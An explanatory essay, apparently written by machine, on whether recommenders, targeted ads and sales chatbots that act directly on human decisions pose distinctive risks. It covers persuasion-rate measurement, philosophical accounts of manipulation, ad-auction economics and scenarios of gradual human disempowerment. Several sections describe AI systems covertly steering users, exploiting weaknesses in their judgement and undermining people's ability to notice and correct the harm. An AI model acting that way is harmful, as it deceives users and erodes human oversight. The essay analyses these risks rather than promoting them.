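# Do AI systems that act directly on human decisions pose distinctive risks?

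## What direct and indirect influence on decisions mean

The contraceptive pill changed decisions about marriage and careers by changing what was possible. A woman who could put off having children could also put off marrying or start a long professional training, though how much of the change the pill itself caused is a question for historians. A video feed influences the viewer's decision to keep watching or stop by choosing which clip comes next, while the viewer remains as able as before to put the phone away.

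The pill influences decisions indirectly, by changing the options, costs, incomes or relationships a person faces. The feed influences them directly, by acting on what a person notices, believes, feels or wants. Preachers, advertisers and salespeople have always relied on direct influence. But recommender systems, targeted advertisements and chatbots now exert it automatically and on a very large scale, and many of the firms that run them earn more when behaviour changes. The dispute is over whether this creates a distinctive risk, one that differs from the risks of other technologies in how it arises, how large it is, or how well people can notice and correct it.

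Direct and indirect influence can lead to the same behaviour. In 2003 a South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients and varied the letters at random, in an experiment reviewed in *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010). Adding a photograph of a woman to the letter raised the share of clients who applied from 8.5 to 9.1 per cent, and so did lowering the interest rate from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. The lower rate influenced clients indirectly, by making the loan cheaper, while the photograph influenced them directly, without changing the loan.

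### Six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. They ask what leads people to revise their views of what is good or right and to act on the new views, which is a narrower subject than decisions in general. They do not claim that the list is complete or that any one mechanism matters most. They also do not sort the six into direct and indirect influence, but most are clearly one or the other.

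| Mechanism | Example from Danaher and Sætra | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options | Mechanical ventilators kept bodies alive after brain death, so doctors could preserve organs for donation | Indirect |
| Changing the costs of a decision | Cheap contraception made sex outside marriage much less risky | Indirect |
| Enabling new relationships | Digital communication connects people with distant others; robots and AI systems may become partners themselves | Mostly indirect |
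| Changing burdens within relationships | Email and smartphones created an expectation of quick replies | Indirect |
| Shifting power within relationships | Citizens can film the police, and states can watch their citizens | Indirect |
| Changing perception | Ultrasound images present the foetus to its parents as a separate being | Direct |

Contraception shows that indirect influence can change values deeply. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the annual risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent to under 5 per cent. Once the risk fell, more people had sex outside marriage, and the taboo against it weakened. Some of those people had children, and the stigma against births outside marriage then weakened too. No one had to argue people out of the old morality, so a deep change in values does not prove direct influence.

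Perception is the hard case because, in one sense, every influence on a decision passes through it. As Danaher and Sætra point out, a new option changes nobody's beliefs until people become aware of it. The distinction still holds because a woman who learns of the pill notices a real change in her circumstances, whereas a feed can change what its viewer notices while the circumstances stay the same. Ultrasound shows that influence can be direct without anyone trying to persuade. The image gives parents a new way to think about the foetus, whether or not the doctor wants a particular decision, and its effect depends on the beliefs they already hold.

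The distinction between direct and indirect influence doesn't match the taxonomy's categories in two cases. Danaher and Sætra place the algorithmic selection of posts on Facebook and Twitter under changing costs, because it makes true beliefs harder to obtain. By the definitions above, this selection is direct influence, since it acts on what people notice and believe. They place AI companions under new relationships. Gaining a companion changes a person's situation, but a companion that talks can also change what the person thinks and wants.

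Most products have both kinds of influence. A car changes where its owner can live and work, and manufacturers also advertise it. A feed steers viewers' attention and also takes up time they could have spent on something else. Danaher and Sætra find all six mechanisms at work in the smartphone. It therefore makes sense to apply the labels to particular effects of a product rather than to the whole product.

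The two kinds of influence can also work against each other. Danaher and Sætra describe sociologist Stephen Barley's study of American car sales. Showroom salespeople frequently lied to win customers over and created false urgency to close the sale that day. Internet and telephone sales let customers compare prices and hang up, and the salespeople, now working mostly by phone, adopted a more honest style. By shifting power between buyer and seller, the technology indirectly weakened the salespeople's direct influence on customers.

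### What the three products do

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as videos, posts, songs or goods. It typically predicts how the user will respond to each item, puts the items with the best predicted responses at the top, records what the user does, and uses that record to improve its next predictions. Engagement optimisation means ranking items or training the system to increase measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time or return visits. A preference shift is a change in what the user wants that is caused by the system. Someone who comes for cooking videos and a year later wants mostly political ones may have had such a shift, but people's tastes also change for other reasons, and the viewing record alone is not enough to identify the cause.

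A targeted advertisement is one whose audience or content the seller or platform chooses using data about the individual. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how companies combine traces of a person's purchases, finances, employment and online activity into a profile that may hold thousands of data points. Patterns in these profiles indicate when and how to approach that person. The advertiser pays in the hope of a conversion, usually a purchase or a sign-up, and platforms commonly sell the space by auction. The paper contrasts roadside advertisements, which reach people only as they drive past, with digital interfaces that adjust to each user in real time and keep learning. This account describes what the technology allows, not how many decisions it changes.

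A sales chatbot holds a conversation with a shopper. The shopper describes a need, a language model (software that generates text) asks questions or compares goods, and it then suggests a product. Where someone has paid to have that product suggested, the suggestion is a sponsored recommendation. A chatbot can respond to the objection that a shopper has just typed, which neither a feed nor a banner advertisement can do. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of them employed by Google, give three reasons why AI persuasion has a new risk profile:

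- a system can adjust its approach to the user's replies as they come in;
- long interactions allow persuasion in steps small enough to escape notice;
- nobody reviews most of the enormous number of conversations.

The second reason is a conjecture about what users fail to see. The first and third describe how the products work. A human salesperson can also adjust to replies, so the novelty is more in the number of conversations than in the technique.

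### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or choices by communication, honest or not. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the word in much this way, including messages with or without information but excluding coercion and payment. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding itself or exploiting a weakness in judgement. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Manipulation in Raz's sense is therefore a form of direct influence. Its exact definition is disputed. Susser and colleagues treat concealment as essential, but many people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are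 visible. Real conversations also tend to contain both honest and manipulative elements. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. If an experiment only counts how many people changed their minds, it cannot show which of these elements persuaded them.

### Three questions about the risk

A risk can be distinctive because the harm arises differently, is larger, or is harder to notice and correct, and it can have one of these features without the others. For example, a chatbot might influence people in a way no earlier product did and still do little harm, while a familiar sales trick might do a lot of harm once a company can repeat it to a hundred million people. Only the size of the harm has a simple numerical measure, and that measure tracks changes in behaviour, which may be good or bad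 for the person concerned.

People have often been slow to notice the indirect harms of older technologies too. Danaher and Sætra give the example of carbon-based transport, which was obviously convenient from the start but whose damage to air quality and climate became clear much later. They suggest, as a hypothesis worth exploring, that technology tends to reduce the immediate burdens of a choice while increasing the later ones. A delay in noticing harm therefore doesn't make direct influence distinctive. A stronger reason to call it distinctive would be that it acts on the attention and judgement a person needs to detect it.

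### The persuasion rate

To compare the size of effects across studies, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes. An experimenter needs a treatment group, to which the message goes, and a control group. The rate, in per cent, is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the sender wants, such as buying or voting, and eT and eC are the shares of those groups who receive the message. The share who would act without any message is y0. Where nobody can observe y0, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC in its place.

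To derive the formula, suppose that the people who receive the message in each group are a random sample of that group, and that the message converts a constant fraction of the unconvinced among them. The share acting in group i is then y0 + ei × f × (1 − y0), with f as a fraction. Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

In an invented example, an online shop has 1,000 visitors in a treatment group and 1,000 in a control group. A chatbot recommends a kettle to 500 visitors in the treatment group and to nobody in the control group. The kettle is bought by 230 people in the treatment group and 200 in the control group. The shares who buy are therefore yT = 0.23 and yC = 0.20, and the shares who see the recommendation are eT = 0.5 and eC = 0. Since nobody in the control group saw the recommendation, y0, the share who would buy without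 it, is also 0.20. The rate is 100 × 0.03/0.5 × 1/0.8 = 7.5 per cent. This matches a direct count, because about 400 of the 500 people who saw the recommendation would not have bought a kettle without it, and it led 30 of those 400 to buy one.

Both corrections can matter a great deal. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises voter turnout by one percentage point, which seems like a small effect. If only 10 per cent of the treatment group received it, and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 per cent. Rates for real campaigns vary widely. For a 1998 election in New Haven, they calculate a rate of 15.6 per cent for door-to-door canvassing and about 1 per cent for mailed cards. They warn that the rate depends on the message, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believes. It is also an average, so it does not show how much effect one more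 message would have.

Jun and Lee (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. Researchers want to know the probability that a person who would not act without a message would act with it. No one can observe the same person in both conditions, so researchers have to infer this probability from groups. They must assume that the message puts nobody off, because people it deters would cancel out some of those it persuades. The estimate is also wrong if the people who receive the message differ from those who do not.

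That second problem matters for targeted advertising, which aims to choose recipients who are not typical. Suppose the kettle shop's 500 recommendations reached all 200 of the people who were going to buy anyway. The 30 extra sales then came from the other 300 recipients, so the message changed the behaviour of 10 per cent of them, but the formula still gives 7.5. Now suppose instead that none of the 500 recipients would have bought unprompted, and all of them buy. Together with the 200 people who buy anyway, they bring total sales in the treatment group to 700, and the formula gives an impossible 125 per cent. In the journal version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee conclude that the common measure often overstates the true rate.

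They propose reporting a range when recipients may not be typical. With the original kettle figures, and assuming that the recommendation discourages nobody from buying, their bounds run from 3.75 to about 66 per cent. The range is wide because it covers every visitor who would not otherwise buy, including those the chatbot never approached, and the sales figures don't show how those visitors would have responded.

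## Philosophical arguments over whether direct influence is a different kind of risk

The main philosophical argument for treating direct influence as a different kind of risk is that it may change how people judge the technology that is harming them. By contrast, when a factory pollutes a river, the pollution doesn't change how people downstream judge the harm. They can see the dead fish, test the water and press the government to act, though this may take decades.

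### The argument from impaired correction

The case has four premises:

1. People limit a technology's harms by judging its effects and changing course.
2. A system that acts on judgement can alter the faculty that does this correcting.
3. People whose judgement has changed in this way may fail to notice the harm, or may stop regarding it as harm.
4. A polluting factory leaves its victims' judgement intact.

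If all four are true, the harms of direct influence can escape correction where the factory's do not.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, come close to this argument when they warn that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control. If machines held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the machines, or drift towards whatever makes people more predictable and profitable customers. People with those beliefs would then have to decide whether to restrain the machines. They present this as a possibility, and have in mind systems far more persuasive than today's, such as ones that surpass 99 per cent of humans.

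The first premise, that people limit harm by judging effects and changing course, is true of many technologies but leaves out another restraint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to keep them going, so practices that ruined the people who followed them tended to die out. For example, a sect that starves its members will eventually have none left, even if they never see the practice as harmful. This restraint is slow and allows a great deal of suffering, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

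People also correct each other's mistakes. The victim of a romance scam may be the last to recognize it, while a sister or a bank clerk sees it at once. To escape correction entirely, an influence has to either sway the people who would raise the alarm or lead the victim to ignore them.

The second premise is easy to grant because it requires only that a system *can* alter people's ability to correct their mistakes. An advertisement that sells someone a pair of shoes has changed one decision, and the buyer can still notice that the shoes don't fit. The argument needs cases where the system affects that ability itself, such as a chatbot that convinces a lonely user that friends who complain about the chatbot are merely jealous. How often products do this is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts,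 describes limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and calls for more research under realistic conditions.

The third premise covers two different failures. A person may fail to notice a harm, which is a mistake someone else could point out. Or they may no longer regard it as a harm, in which case their standards have changed, and it isn't obvious that the old ones were better. People also approve of harmless changes in themselves, such as learning to love opera. A user's present approval therefore can't settle whether a preference shift did damage, and neither can the disapproval they would have felt beforehand.

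The fourth premise draws too sharp a contrast with the factory, though a narrower difference remains. Lead from a smelter can damage children's brains. Factory owners can also pay for advertising and lobby politicians, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth in the same way. But a factory owner who wants to quiet the neighbours usually has to make a separate effort, and the smoke does its harm whether or not that effort succeeds. A persuasive system might do harm and weaken objections to that harm by the same means.

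### Features said to be new

People have always influenced one another's judgement, so the argument also needs a reason to think that AI does it differently. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that the difference is a feedback loop, in which a system tries to influence a user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats until it achieves its sponsor's goal. He compares the system to a thermostat and the user to the house.

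In his imagined example, a man sits in a coffeehouse wearing glasses that add computer-generated images to his surroundings. The glasses show a couple at the next table chatting about their new car, and he takes them for real customers. When his gaze and pupils show interest in the engine, the couple talk about performance, and when the sound system bores him, they stop discussing it.

Burtell and Woodside emphasise personalised persuasion at scale and a shift of persuasive power towards whoever has the money, data and expertise. Together, the two accounts list five features that might set AI apart, though older media and human salespeople had each of them to some degree.

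| Feature | Print | Television | Human salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Slight, through mailing lists and specialist magazines | Slight, through the choice of programme and region | Yes |
| Live adaptation to the listener | No | No, audience figures arrive later | Yes |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Only if a company employs many |
| Concealment | Advertisements that imitate articles | Paid product placement | Undisclosed commissions, feigned friendship |
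| Control by few firms | In places where a few owners hold the newspapers | Often, where a few networks dominate | Rarely |

No earlier medium had all five together. Television reached millions of people with one message, while a salesperson adapted the message to one customer at a time. Burtell and Woodside give the example of celebrity endorsements. A company can't film a separate advertisement for every customer, but a chatbot that acts as a user's romantic partner could answer a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that has paid for the mention. This combination mostly supports the claim that the harm could be larger, rather than the claim that it is a new kind of harm, because people could already be misled by a persuasive friend who was secretly earning a commission.

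The combination also affects who can notice a problem. When a television advertisement misleads people, competitors and journalists see it too and can complain. A message written for one person may have no other witness. Sales talks in a customer's living room had no witnesses either, but a dishonest salesperson could visit only a limited number of homes.

Rosenberg lists seven advantages that an AI agent would have over the person it talks to, and says that several have no equivalent between humans. His strongest example is what he calls continuity asymmetry. A platform can show the user a new character each time but keep everything it learned in earlier conversations, so the user believes they are meeting a stranger. Shops that share customer records do part of this, but their staff don't pretend not to know the customer. He also argues that the user can't read an avatar's feelings, because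 its expressions are entirely fabricated. Practised salespeople also fake their feelings, though less completely.

The thermostat comparison assumes that the persuader's tactics work, which is what it needs to prove. A thermostat controls the temperature because the heater reliably warms the house. A persuader can use feedback to find the tactic that works best on a given person, but if all its tactics are weak, the best one will be weak too. Rosenberg himself writes that using AI agents to sell customers more is "not a societal threat", and worries more about propaganda spread by the same method.

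Burtell and Woodside are less sure that AI will out-persuade people. A model can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, it never tires, and it has no reputation to protect. But it has no body language, it has never tasted the food it recommends, and people may distrust it. Rosenberg's avatars would have faces and voices, which would remove some of these handicaps. Burtell and Woodside also cite an in-house study of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, which found an average of 23 conversational turns per session, against nine for text conversations between people. Longer conversations would give a persuader more opportunities, but the study's figures don't measure how far users' decisions changed.

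### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues locate the danger in manipulation, which they define as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Coercion and reasoned argument fall outside this definition because the person usually knows what is happening. Deception counts as manipulation because it works through beliefs that the victim doesn't realise are false.

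They apply the definition to nudges, which are changes to the setting of a choice meant to steer the outcome. A nutrition label is a nudge but not manipulation, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias that diners don't notice. It might still be justified if the health benefit were large enough.

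They argue that digital technology suits this kind of influence because companies hold detailed profiles of their users and because people stop noticing familiar devices. An experienced phone user focuses on the message or the map and no longer sees how the screen is arranged, so the arrangement can steer their decisions unnoticed.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses. Manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they didn't choose or act for reasons that aren't their own. It therefore does some harm even when it leaves people better off. For example, someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but also puzzled about what had happened to them. Not everyone will accept that a hidden push towards a goal the person already has is harmful, and anyone who cares only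 about how people's lives turn out will want evidence of a bad result.

If this account is right, manipulation always impairs correction to some extent, because people can't adjust for an influence they can't detect. But the impairment may be temporary. Susser and colleagues say that once people learn of an influence, they can take it into account like any other. They warn that merely notifying people of the manipulation isn't enough, and that people need to know who is manipulating them, how and why.

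Susser and colleagues concede that worries about manipulative advertisements are much older than the internet and that many targeted advertisements are harmless. Listing a doctor's contact details on a health website is not manipulative, but an advertisement for a psychiatrist would be if the advertiser showed it only to people it suspected of depression, at the hours when it expected them to feel worst. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, and that targeting may make an old practice subtler and harder to resist.

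The requirement of intention is hard to apply to software that learns. A recommender system might learn to show insecure teenagers certain videos because they then watch longer, although no engineer meant to exploit their insecurity. Burtell and Woodside therefore drop the requirement. They cite the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see, without requiring that the system exploit a weakness. A shopping chatbot that hid its commission but gave only sound reasons would arguably be manipulative under this definition, while Susser and colleagues would first ask which weakness it had exploited.

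### Harm to individuals and harm to society

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) examine the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. They think critics of this practice misidentify the source of its harm. They distinguish interactional objections, which concern what a company does to a particular user, from structural objections, which concern the social arrangements that result from millions of such interactions. For privacy, exploitation and manipulation, they argue that the structural objection is stronger.

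Suppose a company infers a man's sexuality from his music, podcasts and browsing. Benn and Lazar doubt that the inference alone wrongs him, because the records aren't sensitive in themselves, the service helped to produce them, and people are generally free to draw conclusions from what they legitimately know. Asking for his consent would do little to protect him, because if a fifth of users share their data, a company may be able to make reliable predictions about the rest even if they refuse. The structural objection to this loss of privacy is that the trade in influence gives companies a permanent reason to record more of people's lives, and that a society where someone can watch everyone is less free and less equal, even if the watchers leave most people alone.

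The argument about exploitation also depends on how many people are involved. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so exchanging it for a free search engine isn't clearly a bad bargain. Benn and Lazar imagine millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many of the pieces duplicated. A collector who buys a full set and pays to assemble it hasn't obviously cheated any of the sellers. Together, however, users make possible a great deal of wealth, knowledge and power, and a few companies decide what to do with it. Benn and Lazar think elected governments should have decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data during the COVID-19 pandemic, but executives at Apple and Google made that choice.

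They reject the view that manipulation has to be covert. Many weaknesses can be exploited even when people know about them. For example, a gambler may understand exactly why the machine flashes and still keep playing. But they judge the harm to most individuals to be modest, because any one attempt will probably fail and usually concerns something small, such as which brand to buy. They make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what recommender systems and advertisements showed them.

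Small chances of influencing each person can still add up to a large effect, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. If a campaign reached ten million voters and changed the vote of one in 200, it would move 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, although nearly everyone it reached would have voted the same way without it. The effects only add up if they favour the same side. Two rival campaigns with equally good tools might largely cancel each other out, whereas a platform that favoured one side would have no equivalent opponent. Benn and Lazar therefore care more about how few people control the tools than about any single vote. They say that automated influence has surely played a significant role in recent political upheavals, but their argument about power doesn't depend on that claim.

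The suspicion that people are being manipulated can do damage even when it is false. Benn and Lazar use the example of the Cylons from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that look human and that a distant controller can reprogramme. If citizens thought that some of their neighbours were Cylons, they would stop arguing with them in good faith, even if none of them were. Critics who exaggerate the power of automated influence may therefore add to the distrust they complain about.

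Benn and Lazar also extend the example to correction. They imagine that something in the water might be turning people into Cylons, but only one private company can test the water and it won't publish the results. The public's judgement might be sound, but it has no evidence. A factory can hide its records too, but its neighbours can still sample the river, while outsiders have no similarly easy way to sample millions of private feeds.

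The structural view also extends the argument from impaired correction to groups. Personalised feeds leave citizens with fewer facts in common, and companies encourage them to treat each problem as a matter of individual choice and consent. Both make it harder for users to bargain together. Benn and Lazar acknowledge that some researchers doubt how isolated people's information is, so the loss of common facts is less certain than the concentration of power. Remedies are also difficult, because holding platforms to common standards requires a strong authority. Benn and Lazar see dangers in giving that power to either companies or governments, a problem they call a crisis of legitimacy.

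### Control and value collapse

Popular criticism often goes further than any of these philosophers and claims that apps control their users. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, reconstructs the argument behind this claim. Its premises are that things on a screen can capture attention automatically and people can't prevent it, that designers of apps and platforms capture attention in this way, and that a sustained loss of control over attention is harmful. Its conclusion is that automated influence is harmful.

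White replies partly with evidence from psychology. The control argument relies on a sharp division between attention that people direct according to their goals and attention that a flash or a noise captures. Recent research has found influences that fit neither category, including past rewards, mood and motivation. Experience can even make a familiar distraction easier to ignore. White adds that most targeted advertisements have little effect on what people do.

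This refutes the claim that people cannot look away. But critics could make the weaker claim that looking away is so hard that many people regularly fail, which would be bad enough. The weak influence of advertisements also doesn't show that feeds have weak influence, because a feed can keep someone watching for three hours without selling them anything.

White still thinks automated influence is harmful, and he explains the harm with two ideas from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when a simple measure replaces a richer value in someone's reasoning. For example, a person buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps, which leaves out sleep, food and stress. Another joins a social network to make friends and ends up counting followers. This can lead to value collapse. Because values guide attention, people who care about the number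 stop looking at the experiences that might have shown them what it leaves out.

White cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that values guide attention. Participants learned to associate a colour with a monetary reward. In later tasks, that colour slowed their search for a new target, even though it was no longer relevant. The result supports one step in White's argument, but it doesn't show that follower counts narrow anyone's idea of friendship, and White admits that the experimental conditions were unlike those online.

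If value collapse happens, it fits the argument from impaired correction better than control does. Users can still look elsewhere but have lost the motive, so they never find the evidence that something has gone wrong. But a step counter can narrow people's values without arguing with them or learning their weaknesses, and so can school marks and sales targets. Nguyen's account also assumes that richer values are better, which won't always be true, since an obsession with steps may improve a sedentary person's health.

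### Objections to singling out direct influence

Honest argument is also a form of direct influence. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking acts on what the patient believes and wants, and most patients would prefer the explanation to a higher tobacco tax. Good arguments also improve the judgement that people use to correct their mistakes. The case for a distinctive risk therefore has to be about influence that weakens or bypasses judgement, rather than direct influence as such. This is a serious concession, because a single chatbot may both improve a person's judgement and weaken or bypass it in the same conversation.

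Even honest persuasion might cause trouble if too much of it came from one source. Rosenberg points out that an AI agent could overwhelm a listener with carefully chosen facts, faster than anyone could check them. Each fact might be true. If millions of people took their arguments from the same few systems, they could all acquire the same errors at once, and fewer people would disagree and might notice the mistakes.

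Every technology shapes minds. Clocks changed how people think about time, and ultrasound changed how parents see a foetus. Susser and colleagues acknowledge this, and they define manipulation narrowly because they find broader ideas, such as "techno-social engineering", too blunt to pick out particular abuses. These examples count against the claim that AI is the first technology to affect thought. They are a weaker objection to Rosenberg's feedback loop, because a clock doesn't detect how its owner is thinking and adjust itself to change that thinking. Broadcasters did measure their audiences and drop unpopular programmes, so the feedback loop is new only in how quickly it adjusts and how closely it fits one person.

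Kulveit and colleagues suggest instead that the greater danger may be indirect. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people's work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of the United States' national income for over a century. If AI did their work, most people would lose their main source of income and with it their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without any sudden takeover by machines.

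This can happen without deception, since citizens might understand their situation perfectly and still find that strikes no longer put pressure on anyone. Correcting a harm takes power as well as judgement, so a technology that removes people's power can prevent correction just as surely as one that distorts their judgement. This possibility challenges the contrast with the factory more strongly than lead poisoning or lobbying does, because it concerns AI itself and could affect nearly everyone.

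The gradual disempowerment account is also a forecast, since it requires AI to replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Direct influence on decisions needs no such assumption, because feeds and advertisements already exist, although how much harm they do is a separate question.

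The two dangers are also less separate than the objection suggests, because Kulveit and colleagues' account of indirect displacement relies partly on direct influence. They explain people's failure to notice and stop their loss of influence in part by arguing that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping public opinion. They add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise.

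## Economic models of why firms pay to change behaviour

Companies mostly try to influence people to earn money. Search engines and social networks earn much of their revenue by auctioning the chance to show a user an advertisement. Because of the rules of these auctions, a platform gains when its users become more likely to click or buy.

### How an advertising auction turns behaviour into revenue

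Suppose someone searches for running shoes. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, describe the type of auction that Google introduced in 2002. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Each shop enters a bid, the most it will pay if someone clicks its advertisement.
2. The platform predicts how likely the user is to click each advertisement.
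3. It multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate and ranks the advertisements by the result.
4. If the user clicks, the shop pays the smallest amount that would have kept it ahead of the shop ranked below.

The click rate affects a platform's revenue as much as the bid does. If a shop pays $2 a click to advertise a pair of shoes, 1,000 showings of the advertisement earn the platform $20 when 1 per cent of users click and $30 when 1.5 per cent do, even though the shoes are the same.

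The fourth step complicates this sum. If shop A bids $2 a click and 1.5 per cent of users would click its advertisement, 1,000 showings are worth $30. Shop B bids $2.50, but only 1 per cent would click, so 1,000 showings are worth $25. Shop A wins with the lower bid and pays about $1.67 a click, because 15 clicks at that price match B's $25. If A then writes a better advertisement and 2 per cent of users click, its price falls to $1.25 a click and the platform still receives $25. But if click rates rise by half for both shops, the platform receives $37.50. With fixed bids, a shop gains by being more persuasive than its rivals, while the platform gains when users respond more to advertisements in general.

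Overture, which began auctioning search advertisements in 1997, charged each advertiser its own bid. Edelman and colleagues explain that an advertiser who bid $2.01 would find a rival at $2.02, raise its own bid to $2.03, and so on, which gave an advantage to whoever had the fastest bidding software. The later payment rule reduced this problem, because advertisers who pay only what it takes to beat the next-highest bid have less reason to keep adjusting their own.

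According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, rankings in today's auctions also take account of an advertisement's relevance and what users find on the page it leads to, which gives users some protection against useless results. Advertisers must also clear a minimum score. If the minimum for the top of the page is 40 and five advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, only two appear there, and the second pays just enough to beat 40. So the runner-up's bid doesn't always set the price, and market power can also raise prices. In August 2024 a US court found that Google had charged above-competitive prices for search text advertisements, according to the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

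Advertisers care more about sales than clicks, and what platforms sell has moved closer to sales. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that an advertiser can choose a goal such as app installations. Meta then combines the bid with each person's probability of installing the app, and shows the advertisement to the people most likely to install it. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes campaigns in which the advertiser pays only for conversions.

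A platform advertising running shoes can raise the rate of clicks or conversions by finding people who already want them, making people want them, or disguising the advertisement as an ordinary search result. All three may bring in the same revenue. The platform is also paid for people who would have bought the shoes anyway, like the 200 customers in the kettle example, so its revenue doesn't measure how much behaviour it changed. Finding out how much of an advertiser's sales the advertisements caused requires experiments.

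### What a platform sells

A washing machine may change how often a household washes its clothes and who does the work, but its maker earns the same from the sale whether the owner washes weekly or daily. A platform that charges by the click, by contrast, earns money only when a user clicks.

This contrast is only partial, because the maker also advertises, perhaps in the same auction, and would sell more machines if people came to believe that a shirt needs washing after one day. Newspapers and television stations sold their audiences' attention long before the internet. The remaining difference is how closely payment follows behaviour. A television station charges for an estimated audience, whereas a platform can charge for one person's purchase and use the record of it to choose what that person sees next.

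Shoshana Zuboff calls forecasts of users' behaviour "prediction products" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), a starting point for *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020). Platforms sell them to advertisers, insurers and political consultants, who typically use them to steer what people do. The term fits the auction only loosely, because the shoe shop buys a place on the page and the platform keeps the forecast that helped to fill it.

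### Three economic views of advertising

Economists disagree about whether this trade harms anyone, partly because they disagree about what advertising does. Bagwell's 2007 survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, distinguishes three views: advertising informs people, changes their tastes, or complements the product.

A runner might learn from an informative ad that a shop sells the shoes she wanted for $60 instead of $80. Her tastes have not changed, so economists can use them to judge the result, and by that standard she is better off. Such advertising can also lower prices by making shops easier to compare. Better targeting of these ads helps her, unless the information is false or leaves out something important.

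If advertising changes tastes, it is unclear which tastes to use as the standard. John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known version of this complaint in *The Affluent Society* (1958), where he argued that producers increasingly create the wants they then satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. Satisfying a want is a weak justification for production if the producer's advertising created the want.

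Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that almost all wants beyond food, shelter and sex come from other people. Nobody is born wanting novels or symphonies, but that doesn't make them worthless. He added that each producer is only one influence among many, so no producer determines what people want. His first point is a good argument against dismissing all acquired tastes. The second is weaker for a platform that chooses most of what a person sees for several hours a day, though even that person has friends and other sources of information.

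Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, tried to avoid choosing between old and new tastes by judging advertising by both. Suppose a firm with some power over its prices advertises until the last dollar it spends on advertising adds exactly a dollar of profit, before subtracting the cost of the advertising. Suppose 60 cents of that profit comes from extra sales and 40 cents from charging existing customers more. The 40 cents only moves money from customers to the firm, so society has spent a dollar to create 60 cents of value, even judged by the new customers' new tastes. Judged by their old tastes, the extra purchases were worth even less. The firm therefore advertises too much by either standard. This argument holds only if advertising raises the price, which informative advertising may not do.

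In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) argued that advertisements need not change tastes. They treat an advertisement as something people consume alongside the product. A runner may enjoy her shoes more after seeing a champion wear them. Economists assessing the advertisement should then count both her greater enjoyment of the shoes and any pleasure or annoyance from the advertisement itself. If viewers dislike advertisements, a broadcaster has to compensate them with free programmes. Becker and Murphy don't conclude that markets always supply the right amount of advertising. The exchange between broadcaster and viewers also depends on people knowing what they are accepting, and users can't ask for compensation for a sponsored recommendation that they mistake for neutral advice.

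### When competition rewards exploiting mistakes

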